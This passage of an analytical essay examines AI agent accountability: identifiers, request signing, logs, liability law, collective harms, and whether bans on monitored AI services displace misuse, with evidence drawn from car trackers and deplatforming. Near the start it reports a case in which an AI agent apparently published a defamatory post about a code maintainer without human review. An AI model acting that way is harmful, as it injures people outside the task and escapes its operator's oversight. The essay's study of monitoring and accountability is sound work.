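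None of this can be verified without the agent's full records. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media, which thinks people are exaggerating what such agents can do, calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent. The attack harmed someone who could not trace it, whichever account is right.

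The operator was in the best position to prevent the post. They could have done so by approving each post before publication, and they could have switched the agent off at once instead of leaving it running for another six days. GitHub could have suspended the account, but the agent's earlier activity there looked much like any contributor's. The model providers could have refused to write the post, but one of them may have received only a request for an angry article about a code review, with no sign that a program would publish it without anyone reading it. Shambaugh could only close the pull request and publish his side of the story. The agent's account became inactive after he asked the operator to shut the agent down.

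### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assessed three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. *Agent identifiers* show whether an AI agent is taking part in an interaction, and which one. *Real-time monitoring* analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that the company running the agent, or a service it is using, can intervene. *Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and actions, for use after something has gone wrong.

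In the matplotlib case, an identifier linked to the agent's operator would have spared Shambaugh the public search for the operator. A monitor could have held back a post attacking a named private person until somebody had read it. Logs could have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh can only estimate how likely that is from clues such as the style of the apostrophes.

Agents can also create other agents to do parts of a job. Chan and colleagues point out that stopping the original agent may not stop the others, and that there was no method for telling when one agent had created another. An identifier would therefore have to pass from an agent to any agents it creates.

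A later paper widens the idea. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe technical systems and shared rules outside the agents that shape what they can do. They compare training an agent to behave well with teaching people to drive, and this infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras. They give it three functions:

- **Attribution** connects an agent's actions to a person or company. It can also include certificates about the agent, such as which tools it can access.
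- **Interaction** covers the conditions under which agents deal with others. A website might keep their traffic separate from everyone else's, or a user might have a way to step in before an action takes effect.
- **Response** deals with harm that has already begun, through incident reports and "rollbacks" that undo an agent's actions.

A certificate can protect outsiders without any action on their part. If websites turn away agents that lack certain safeguards, those agents can do less damage. But this works only if many websites check certificates, and identifiers also depend on wide adoption. Rollbacks and user controls help even if few companies adopt them. A rollback can cancel a mistaken order, but it can't undo the effect of a defamatory post on people who have already read it.

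### From a complaint to a person

Suppose an agent books 40 restaurant tables for a Saturday night in false names, and nobody turns up. The restaurant's owner has never used an AI service. With identifiers and logs in place, a complaint could travel as follows:

1. The owner gives the booking website the times of the false reservations.
2. The website finds that each request carried a digital signature, which it checked at the time, from a particular agent provider. The requests also carried a code for one of that provider's accounts, which did not reveal the customer's name.
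3. The website sends the provider the code and the times.
4. The provider finds the account and reads the agent's log, to see whether the customer asked for false bookings or the agent made them by mistake.
5. The provider closes the account or repairs the fault. If the owner wants compensation, a court can order the provider to disclose the customer's name.

The name stays private until the last step. Chan and colleagues compare this arrangement to car licence plates, which connect a vehicle to a person through a registry. They stress that linking an agent to a legal identity does not require making that identity public.

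The signature in the second step already exists in a protocol called Web Bot Auth, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. An agent's operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own web domain. The agent signs every request with the secret key. A website that receives a request fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature, so it no longer has to trust the name a visiting program gives itself, which any program can copy.

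The signature has to cover the domain the agent is contacting, but it covers a form's contents only if the agent adds a separate fingerprint of them, which most automated traffic lacks. So the signature may prove that the provider's agent contacted the booking website at 3.14 pm without proving what the agent entered. To establish that, the website would need to compare its records with the provider's log, and the complaint would fail if the provider had kept no log or refused to cooperate.

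The matplotlib complaint would have failed even sooner, because the agent's requests didn't go through an agent company before reaching GitHub. The operator ran the agent on a private virtual machine with its own accounts. If the operator had signed the requests from an anonymously registered domain, Shambaugh would have learned only that the same unknown person had sent all of them.

### What companies were using by late 2026

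Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before it had any official status. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, proposed it in May 2025 and was using it by July. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. Identifying agents was still a recurring problem at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

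| Standard or product | What it identifies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The service that sent a request | Draft standard, already in use |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's service | Signs its requests |
| Google-Agent | Google's service | Experimental; signs only some requests |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Amazon's service | Signs browser traffic; Amazon plans separate keys for customers |
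| Cloudflare's Hashed User ID | One account behind a shared agent | Available to Cloudflare's customers since November |
| Cloudflare's identity service | A user, through a permanent web address | Lets users remain pseudonymous |

Most of these identify a company, which is of limited use if millions of people share its agent. In Cloudflare's example, an attack comes through an agent platform, and blocking the platform stops the attack but also stops honest users who only want to order a pizza. The Hashed User ID is meant to let a website act against one abusive account and leave the others alone.

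Cloudflare announced that tool in November in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), along with a coalition to develop open standards. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members. The company lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, including disputed purchases and abused passwords, and argues that the websites bear nearly all the costs. Cloudflare sells protection to websites, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its proposals concentrate on agents that companies host and deal separately with those that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw.

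In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard also worked with Cloudflare on systems that use the same kind of signature for purchases by agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, joined a project in July 2026 to show who is behind an agent.

This list of adopters does not show what share of agents sign their requests. More than half of the traffic reaching websites on Cloudflare's network is automated, and agents are the fastest-growing part, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Google still advises websites to rely mainly on older checks of network addresses. Some agents work inside a customer's ordinary browser, and Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026) warns that a website may be unable to tell these agents apart from the customer.

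### Who is legally responsible for a software agent?

Finding the person behind an agent does not settle whether that person has to pay. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has long had rules for when a representative harms an outsider. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, in which a "principal" agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, usually in dealings with a third party.

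If an employee injures a third party while doing their job, the employer generally has to pay, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This rule does not apply to software, because a program is not a legal person. The *Restatement*, published in 2006, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So a third party harmed by a program usually has to show that the user was at fault, for example, that the user failed to take reasonable care.

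The difference would matter to Shambaugh if he sued. An employer who told a human assistant to answer critics without asking first would probably be liable for a defamatory reply. To hold the agent's operator liable, Shambaugh would have to argue that the operator was careless to let a program publish unchecked claims about real people. The operator's admission that they told the agent to respond on its own would help him. A California law in force since January 2026 would also help, if it applied. It prevents people who develop, modify or use an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

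Liability is easier to establish when the outsider knows whose software it was. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a price that the airline did not want to honour. The passenger knew whom to sue, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software because they don't think incentives and penalties can govern it as they do a human agent. They would rather use the law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Part of their solution relies on APIs, the interfaces through which one program asks another to do something. A pizza company's API can reject an order for a thousand pizzas, whatever the agent intended. This works well for purchases, where a business can set a sensible limit in advance. It would have done little for Shambaugh, because GitHub's interface lets any user post text and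 the harm came from the text's content.

### Harm that no single account reveals

Thousands of agents can do damage together even if each has an identifiable, honest user. Suppose 10,000 agents, 2,000 from each of five providers, each check a small website for concert tickets once a second. A provider that reviews its accounts separately sees modest traffic from each, but the website receives 10,000 requests a second. If it can handle only 500, it stops working for everyone, including customers who have never used an agent.

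Closing a few accounts would be unfair and useless. If one provider stopped all its agents, the website would still receive 8,000 requests a second. To bring the total down to the 500 it can handle, every agent would have to wait 20 seconds between requests. If four providers agreed to that and the fifth refused, the total would still be 2,400.

A provider could detect its part in the problem by counting requests per website as well as per account, since 2,000 requests a second to one small site would stand out. But if the same 10,000 agents belonged to 1,000 operators with ten each, none would notice anything unusual. Only the website, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, would see the total.

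Some websites have already faced a version of this problem with crawlers, programs that collect pages for AI companies. Requests from OpenAI's GPTBot rose 147 per cent between July 2024 and July 2025, and requests from a Meta crawler rose 843 per cent, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Crawlers differ from agents acting for individual users, but both send requests that a website pays to answer and may gain nothing from.

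Critch's worry about resource consumption and pollution concerns the same pattern on a much larger scale. Environmental law offers a partial solution. Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators calculate how much of a pollutant a damaged river can absorb, then divide that amount among the sources. Similarly, all providers could share a limit on total automated traffic to a website. Someone would have to measure the total, and someone would need the power to enforce each provider's share. Other bodies would have to measure electricity use or financial trading.

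Research on interacting agents suggests that checking them one at a time is not enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes agents that fail to coordinate despite compatible goals, that come into conflict, and that collude at other people's expense. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that agents built on the same model could share its weaknesses. Nearly all of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

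*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) shows that a group of AI agents can behave in ways that its members do not. In each round of the experiment, agents from a group of 24 to 200 were paired at random, and both chose a name from the same list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not, and each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. The groups settled on shared names without central instruction. They also favoured some names over others, even where agents tested alone had shown no preference. The names were harmless, but a company that tested each agent separately would have missed the bias.

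*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to Critch's concern. Five agents shared a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to the limit of 100. If each takes 10 tonnes, the stock recovers fully every month. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes double to only 50, and the same catch the next month empties the lake. Other versions involved a shared pasture and pollution. Even the best model prevented collapse in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Newer models might well do better, but these agents could discuss their plans, which helped them cooperate. Agents from rival providers usually can't do that when they visit the same website.

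### Refusal, privacy and power

People who intend harm have the least reason to identify their agents. A website can let anyone read its pages but require a valid signature before an agent spends money or publishes something. When an agent poses as an ordinary customer, Loosemore recommends limiting the action with a spending cap, a new request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Researchers are also trying to recognise agents from technical traces of their behaviour, as in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). These traces might show what kind of agent visited a website, but linking the agent to a person would take further evidence.

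Forging a signature is difficult without the secret key, but a thief can steal the key, just as the ShinyHunters affiliates stole customers' API keys. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The key's owner has to remove the matching public key from its domain and wait for each website to refresh its stored copy. A valid signature doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the web is building a system that will identify visitors but not show whether to let them in. Even with valid signatures, the restaurant would still have had 40 empty tables, although a limit on bookings per account could have prevented most of them.

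Logs create a different danger, because an agent that manages someone's email, shopping and medical appointments produces a record of their life that would be valuable to a thief, an abusive partner or a government. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting routine details early and keeping only what it needs to investigate complaints. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it only to authorised parties. If an agent presents the same account code to every website, the websites can combine their records of one person, so each should receive a different code.

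Cloudflare has proposed going further with *anonymous credentials*, which let a user prove something, such as being within a limit on requests, without revealing who they are. This would suit the overloaded ticket website, which needs fewer requests and doesn't need names. But if nobody could recover the customer's name, the restaurant's owner would have no one to sue. Chan and colleagues propose making it possible to connect an agent with a legal identity, but not necessarily requiring it. One compromise would be to require the connection for payments and publication but allow anonymous reading.

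The company that decides which agents are genuine also gains power over everyone who needs access to the web. Cloudflare handles more than 16 per cent of global internet traffic, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web*, and in July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default. It also sells tools that let websites charge automated visitors. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Cloudflare was offering agents' users an identity and a wallet. A new agent company that could not get Cloudflare's approval might be shut out of much of the web.

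Web Bot Auth does not need a central registry, because each operator publishes its key on its own domain and any website can check it. In practice, Cloudflare requires operators to register before it treats their traffic as verified, and a small website may find it easier to accept Cloudflare's judgement than to make its own. Competing verifiers would weaken Cloudflare's control over which agents websites accept, if websites could switch between verifiers easily. A rejected operator should also be able to see the reason and appeal to someone outside the company. Many people who lose an AI account cannot do both now.

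## Does misuse stop, or move to a service nobody watches?

A fraudster who is banned from an AI service can sign up with another company, or download an open-weight model and run it on a rented computer, where there may be no provider reviewing what they do. If the fraud then continues as before, the ban has protected nobody. It may have made things slightly worse, because the original provider can no longer see what the fraudster is planning.

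The earlier formula for the spillover benefit dealt with this through a single number, d, the share of prevented harm that comes back by another route. That number depends on how many offenders move and on how much they lose by moving. Separating the two, and merging detection, response and prevention into "the share stopped", gives

net reduction = share of misuse on watched services × share stopped there × (1 − share that moves × usefulness of the substitute).

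Usefulness is 1 if offenders can do as much harm with the substitute as they did before, and 0 if it doesn't help them at all.

Suppose watched services carry 70 per cent of some kind of misuse and stop 60 per cent of what they carry, for a gross reduction of 42 per cent. If half of the stopped misuse moves to an unwatched service that is 80 per cent as useful, offenders recover 40 per cent of what they lost, and the net reduction is about 25 per cent. The table keeps the gross reduction at 42 per cent and varies the share of misuse that moves and the usefulness of the substitute. All of these numbers are invented.

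| Share that moves | Usefulness of the substitute | Net reduction in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.2 | −8% |

The benefit disappears completely only if everyone moves and nobody loses anything by moving. People who object that banned users go elsewhere often show only that some of them do, a much weaker claim. In the last row, oversight increases harm because the substitute suits the offender's purpose better than the watched service did. That should be uncommon, since an offender who knew of a better tool would probably already be using it, but a ban might prompt someone to look for one.

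Displacement also reduces the value of better monitoring. If half of the stopped misuse moves to a substitute that is 80 per cent as useful, raising the share stopped from 60 to 90 per cent adds about 13 percentage points to the net reduction. If all of it moves, the same improvement adds only about 4 points.

Counting the people who move to another service can badly underestimate how much harm moves with them, because those most likely to move may also do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a watched service. Of these, 950 are casual users who each do 1 unit of harm, and 50 are professionals who each do 100. The service stops 60 per cent of each group. Of those it stops, a tenth of the casual users and all the professionals move to a substitute that is 90 per cent as useful. A provider that counted people would find that 14.5 per cent of those it stopped had moved, and would estimate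 that harm fell by 52 per cent. Harm would in fact fall by about 14 per cent, because the professionals would carry on almost as before. To estimate displacement, the provider would therefore have to weight each person by the harm they do.

### Total effort and the weakest link

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island whose residents each own a slice of the coast and build their own section of dike. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so a resident gains nothing by building higher than the neighbours. This is *weakest-link* safety, where one careless member of a group can undo everyone else's work. If the residents were instead filling sandbags for one shared wall, every bag would help, however few the others filled, and safety would depend on *total effort*.

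Hal Varian applied the distinction to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When safety depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others benefit without contributing. When safety depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. Adding members tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. If AI misuse followed the weakest-link pattern, each new capable model without safeguards would be another weak point that safeguards on other models could not make up for.

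In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply these categories to AI in general. They recommend basic safety and monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI, since an unsafe system in one country can endanger people in others. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Users can just as easily switch to a service with less monitoring. But the pattern differs between kinds of harm, so it would be a mistake to call AI safety as a whole a weakest-link problem.

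The number of accidents depends mostly on the combined effort of all providers. If a provider runs 30 per cent of all AI agents and halves the rate at which they damage strangers' property, accidents fall by 15 per cent even if no other provider does anything. Users have little reason to seek out an agent that is more likely to delete someone else's files. Some may still leave because the safer agent is slower or asks for confirmation too often, so a little of the risk can move to other providers.

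Someone who misuses a chatbot casually, such as by asking it on impulse late at night to write threatening messages to a former partner, may give up after a refusal. If so, each provider that refuses prevents some harm. This depends on the alternative taking some effort to find, and would not hold if the person already had an app without safeguards on their phone.

A determined attacker looks for the service with the weakest safeguards. Suppose five services are all capable enough for the attack, and their safeguards block 95, 95, 90, 90 and 30 per cent of attempts. An attacker who knows this uses the worst one and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Improving the two best services to 99 per cent would not change the attacker's chances, but improving the worst to 60 per cent would reduce them to 40 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know which service is weakest has to try several, and each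 failed attempt gives a provider a chance to notice.

An unwatched model helps an attacker only if it is capable enough for the attack. An old model with no safeguards is no threat to a well-defended bank if it cannot find a way in. The capability of the best unwatched models therefore matters more than how many unwatched models there are.

Blomquist and colleagues also describe *best-shot* safety, where one success is enough for everyone, as with a software repair. Once somebody finds a flaw and users install the fix, attackers cannot exploit that flaw on their systems with any model, monitored or not. Protecting the target may therefore do more good against attackers willing to switch tools than further improving a provider's monitoring.

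### How useful are the substitutes in late 2026?

Open-weight models matter most here because a rival commercial service may also monitor its users. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models, which are available only through a company's service. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On its broader index of ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

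The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Semafor also notes that people can remove an open-weight model's guardrails.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If the private benchmarks are a better guide, offenders who switch to open-weight models lose more capability than the public results suggest.

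However, some open-weight models are now good enough for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. These models can presumably also do some of the tasks that criminals would pay for.

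Nobody can measure the total use of open-weight models, because people can run copies privately. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models, found that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. Its customers may be unusual, since they chose a service that makes switching between models easy. Use of open-weight models can still be monitored in many cases, because the largest ones need expensive hardware and many people reach them through hosting companies that could keep records and close accounts. An offender who wants to avoid all oversight has to find a careless host or pay for enough computing power to run the model privately.

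How much an offender loses by switching depends on the task. The Poipet network needed invented identities, translations and office notices, all of which an open-weight model that is a year behind can produce. For that kind of fraud, the substitute is probably almost as useful as the monitored service. But an attempt to find an unknown flaw in a well-defended network could fail because the model is six months behind.

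Providers' threat reports confirm that some offenders switch or combine models, as the studio behind the fake dating apps and the builder of Mali's surveillance system did. The reports do not show what share of banned users move, because a fraudster who switches to a private model disappears from the provider's records just as one who gives up does. A provider could learn more by comparing records with other companies, if they share information about the accounts they close, but nobody would have records of how private models are used. The best measurements of the share that moves come from outside AI.

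### What a delay of a few months is worth

Defenders of monitoring can reply that even a temporary advantage over attackers is valuable. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, open-weight models catch up in July, and software companies need until October to find and repair these flaws. Attackers with access to the closed model would have nine months to exploit them. If monitoring keeps attackers off the closed model, they would have only the three months from July to October.

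The lead that closed models have over open ones protects the public only if providers can keep attackers from using the closed models. Without monitoring, attackers could use the best model from the day it was released, and the weakness of the alternatives wouldn't matter. The gap makes monitoring more valuable, because attackers who are blocked have to use a weaker model.

The defenders also have to use the time. In the same example, a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment is still exposed for 18 months instead of 24. A company that starts work only after the first attack gains nothing, because the attack and the repair both happen six months later. Small organisations may not have access to the stronger model, or anyone who knows how to use it.

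Some harms cannot be patched like a software flaw. People can learn to recognise a fraud, but they forget, and new targets come online every year. Monitoring a closed model also delays misuse of an ability only until open-weight models have it too. Each new closed model starts another period of protection for its newest abilities, while protection against older ones runs out. Providers therefore have most reason to concentrate monitoring on what unwatched models cannot yet do, at least where the aim is to stop determined offenders.

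### Hidden car trackers and visible ones

Car theft provides the best evidence that a private precaution can protect strangers. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on and follow the signal. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60 per cent of stolen cars overall. The average loss was about $1,000 with Lojack and $4,000 without it.

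Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has Lojack, so the device does not make that car any less likely to be stolen than the one next to it. Any fall in thefts therefore benefits all drivers. Ayres and Levitt (1998) set out to measure this benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. Lojack needed an agreement with the police in each area, so it reached different cities at different times. According to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides, the study covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and used data on each city's economy, police and age distribution.

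In central cities, every three Lojack devices prevented about one car theft a year. After Lojack arrived, thefts fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, although crime was also changing quickly for other reasons. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than 10 per cent of the device's total benefit. In high-crime areas, an extra device brought society about 15 times as much benefit as cost, which means far too few people bought one.

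There was little sign that thieves had moved elsewhere or switched to other crimes. Thefts also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, and rates of other crimes barely changed.

A small number of devices could have this effect because professional thieves steal many cars. Only about 2 per cent of cars in an area had Lojack five years after its introduction. If 3 per cent of cars had it, a thief who takes one car would have a 97 per cent chance of avoiding the device. A workshop that takes 50 cars a year to break up for parts would have only a 22 per cent chance (0.97^50), and one that takes 100 would have a 5 per cent chance. A single signal can lead police to the whole workshop, and according to NBER, Lojack helped break up 53 of them in Los Angeles alone.

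In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars were protected, because Ford had an exclusive agreement to fit Lojack to certain models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, examined insurers' records of individual thefts across the country from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for local trends, rather than with cars in states without Lojack, because displaced crime might have affected those cars too.

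The risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thieves took about 22 more cars a year of the same models in states where Ford had not fitted the device, so nearly a fifth of the reduction was offset by thefts from other owners. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular car. Even though the precaution was visible, there were about 97 fewer thefts a year overall.

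The exact share that moved is uncertain. Estimates in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier draft, suggested that thieves replaced most of the prevented thefts with others. The draft also found that thieves avoided three-year-old protected models about as much as new ones, although only 40 per cent of the older cars still had Lojack. If that is right, a precaution can deter people long after it stops being universal, provided they can't tell where it is missing.

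AI services have features of both cases. People can tell a company's chatbot from a model on their own computer as easily as they can tell the make of a car, and they know that the company may review conversations and that nobody reviews the private copy. An offender who worries about being caught can therefore avoid detection, as Mexican thieves could, and more easily than they could, because one AI model's translation of a scam message is a good substitute for another's, whereas a door from one car may not fit a different one.

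Detection is better hidden inside the watched services. A user sees that a request failed but may not know whether it raised an alarm. Someone using an app built on another company's model may not know whose model it is or who can see the records. This uncertainty could protect people with no connection to the services that detect misuse, because an offender cannot tell which apps they could misuse undetected.

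A provider can preserve some of that uncertainty by gathering evidence and later closing a whole network of accounts together. If it instead bans an account seconds after a suspicious request, the user learns which request caused the ban and can reword it next time. But more people may lose money while the provider waits, and secrecy makes it harder for innocent users to challenge a mistake. The public knew that Lojack existed but not where it was installed. A provider could similarly publish what it monitors for and how often it makes mistakes, and let an auditor inspect the rules it keeps confidential.

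Hidden detection deters people only if being caught has serious consequences. Thefts of cars with Lojack, a hidden tracking device, led to arrests three times as often as other car thefts. An AI provider may detect fraudsters as often as Lojack exposes car thieves, but a fraudster who can open a new account in ten minutes has little to fear. Bans would come closer to Lojack's effect if they also led to arrests or to the loss of things that are slow to replace, such as payment accounts.

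### How often does crime move?

Car theft could be an unusually favourable example. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked at a much wider range of crime prevention, reviewing 102 evaluations of *situational* measures such as better locks and street lighting. These measures make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender's character.

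The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of them. In 27 per cent, they found that crime also fell in places, or against targets, that the measure did not cover. Criminologists call this a *diffusion of benefits*. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the gains with the losses nearby. Where crime moved to another area, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction at the original site.

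Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks. That figure doesn't measure how much of the crime moved, so it can't be used in the formula as the share that moves.

Some responses by offenders seem to be more common than others. In a breakdown from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American source of guidance for police, crime moved to another time in 36 per cent of the relevant checks, to another target in 33 per cent, to another type of offence in 26 per cent, and to another place in 23 per cent. Offenders changed their methods in 22 per cent, which is the closest equivalent to changing AI models. Benefits spread most often to other places, in 37 per cent of checks.

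The evidence behind these percentages is uneven. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the original studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and a few gave no data to support their findings. Researchers also usually look for displaced crime nearby, so most of these studies would miss a burglar who starts working in another city, the equivalent of an AI user who moves to an unmonitored service.

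Still, the review is good evidence against the assumption that crime always moves. One possible explanation is that many offenders don't readily switch targets. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 per cent said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Burglars know certain streets well, and an unfamiliar area takes more work and carries risks they cannot judge. Other offenders may think a programme covers a larger area than it does, and so avoid places with no extra protection.

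AI services share these features only in part. Finding another chatbot is easier than learning a new neighbourhood, and someone who has found a model without safeguards can tell thousands of others about it. A program that sends requests to one model may need only a small change to use another. Yet some offenders have put a lot of work into one service. The operators of an automated hacking system, for example, might spend months adjusting its instructions to a particular model, and could lose much of that work when the model changes.

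AI providers could also benefit if offenders believe that protection extends further than it does. If several leading services close a fraud network's accounts in the same week, its members may assume that smaller companies are watching too. Sharing warnings between providers would make that assumption more accurate, at least for services that take part. Experienced offenders would know that these warnings don't stop them from using a private copy of a model.

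### After Twitter removed 70,000 accounts

Social media bans resemble AI bans more closely than locks or car trackers do, because in both cases a company closes an account and its owner can go elsewhere. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. The accounts it suspended included Donald Trump's.

In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 active users, whom they had checked against voter registration records to make sure they were real people. They measured how often these users shared links to websites known for misinformation. After the bans, sharing fell among the people Twitter had removed and also among users who had followed them.

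Many other spreaders of misinformation left without being banned. The panel included about 600 people who had been among the top 0.1 per cent of sharers, and their number fell by more than half, according to *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a university press release. The number of people sharing QAnon conspiracy material fell from about 650 to 200 in two weeks.

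McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the fall in misinformation the bans had caused. The attack on the Capitol happened the same week and might have led people to post less misinformation, or to leave Twitter, even without the bans. The study also covered only Twitter. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies online moderation, told Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, that an increase on other platforms might have offset the reduction.

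Later work makes the result on Twitter itself less clear. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 400 million posts about vaccines from 6.7 million accounts. The targeted accounts became less active after the January removals, but readers shared their remaining posts more often, and the quality of the information fell. The same happened among accounts with similar politics. Communities sceptical of vaccines produced about a quarter of the posts before Twitter's policies began and about 60 per cent by the end of 2022. Broniatowski and colleagues do not claim the policies caused this rise, but it is hard to reconcile with lasting success. They suggest that Twitter's design made it easy to find the same material through neighbouring accounts.

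*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compared Twitter users who had answered a political survey with similar Reddit users, who were exposed to the same news but not to Twitter's bans. The news the Twitter users shared became more extreme at first, then gradually moved towards the centre. Users did not leave Twitter in large numbers, though conservatives were less likely to remain active.

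Two studies that looked beyond a single platform reached opposite conclusions. In January 2021 Parler, a small social network popular with the American right, went offline for about six weeks. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, tracked the web use of about 113,000 people and found that overall activity on similar fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, rose while Parler was unavailable.

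The other study, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024), followed 101 influencers through 165 bans and compared them with influencers whom platforms banned later. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and visits to their Wikipedia page were 43 per cent lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention. Searches and page visits do not depend on which platform someone uses, so they should pick up at least part of any audience that followed an influencer elsewhere.

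The results may differ because the banned people lost different things. An influencer who moves to a small network loses most of an audience of millions, because most followers won't install a new app to keep up with one person. Parler's users lost a website but could find similar people and material on Gab. In the formula, the substitute was therefore much more useful to Parler's users than to the influencers.

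People who move to another service may behave worse there, so a smaller audience does not always mean less harm. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites evidence that users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active on Gab and posted more toxic material there. But *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that members of two communities banned from Reddit generally posted less after they moved to another site, Voat.

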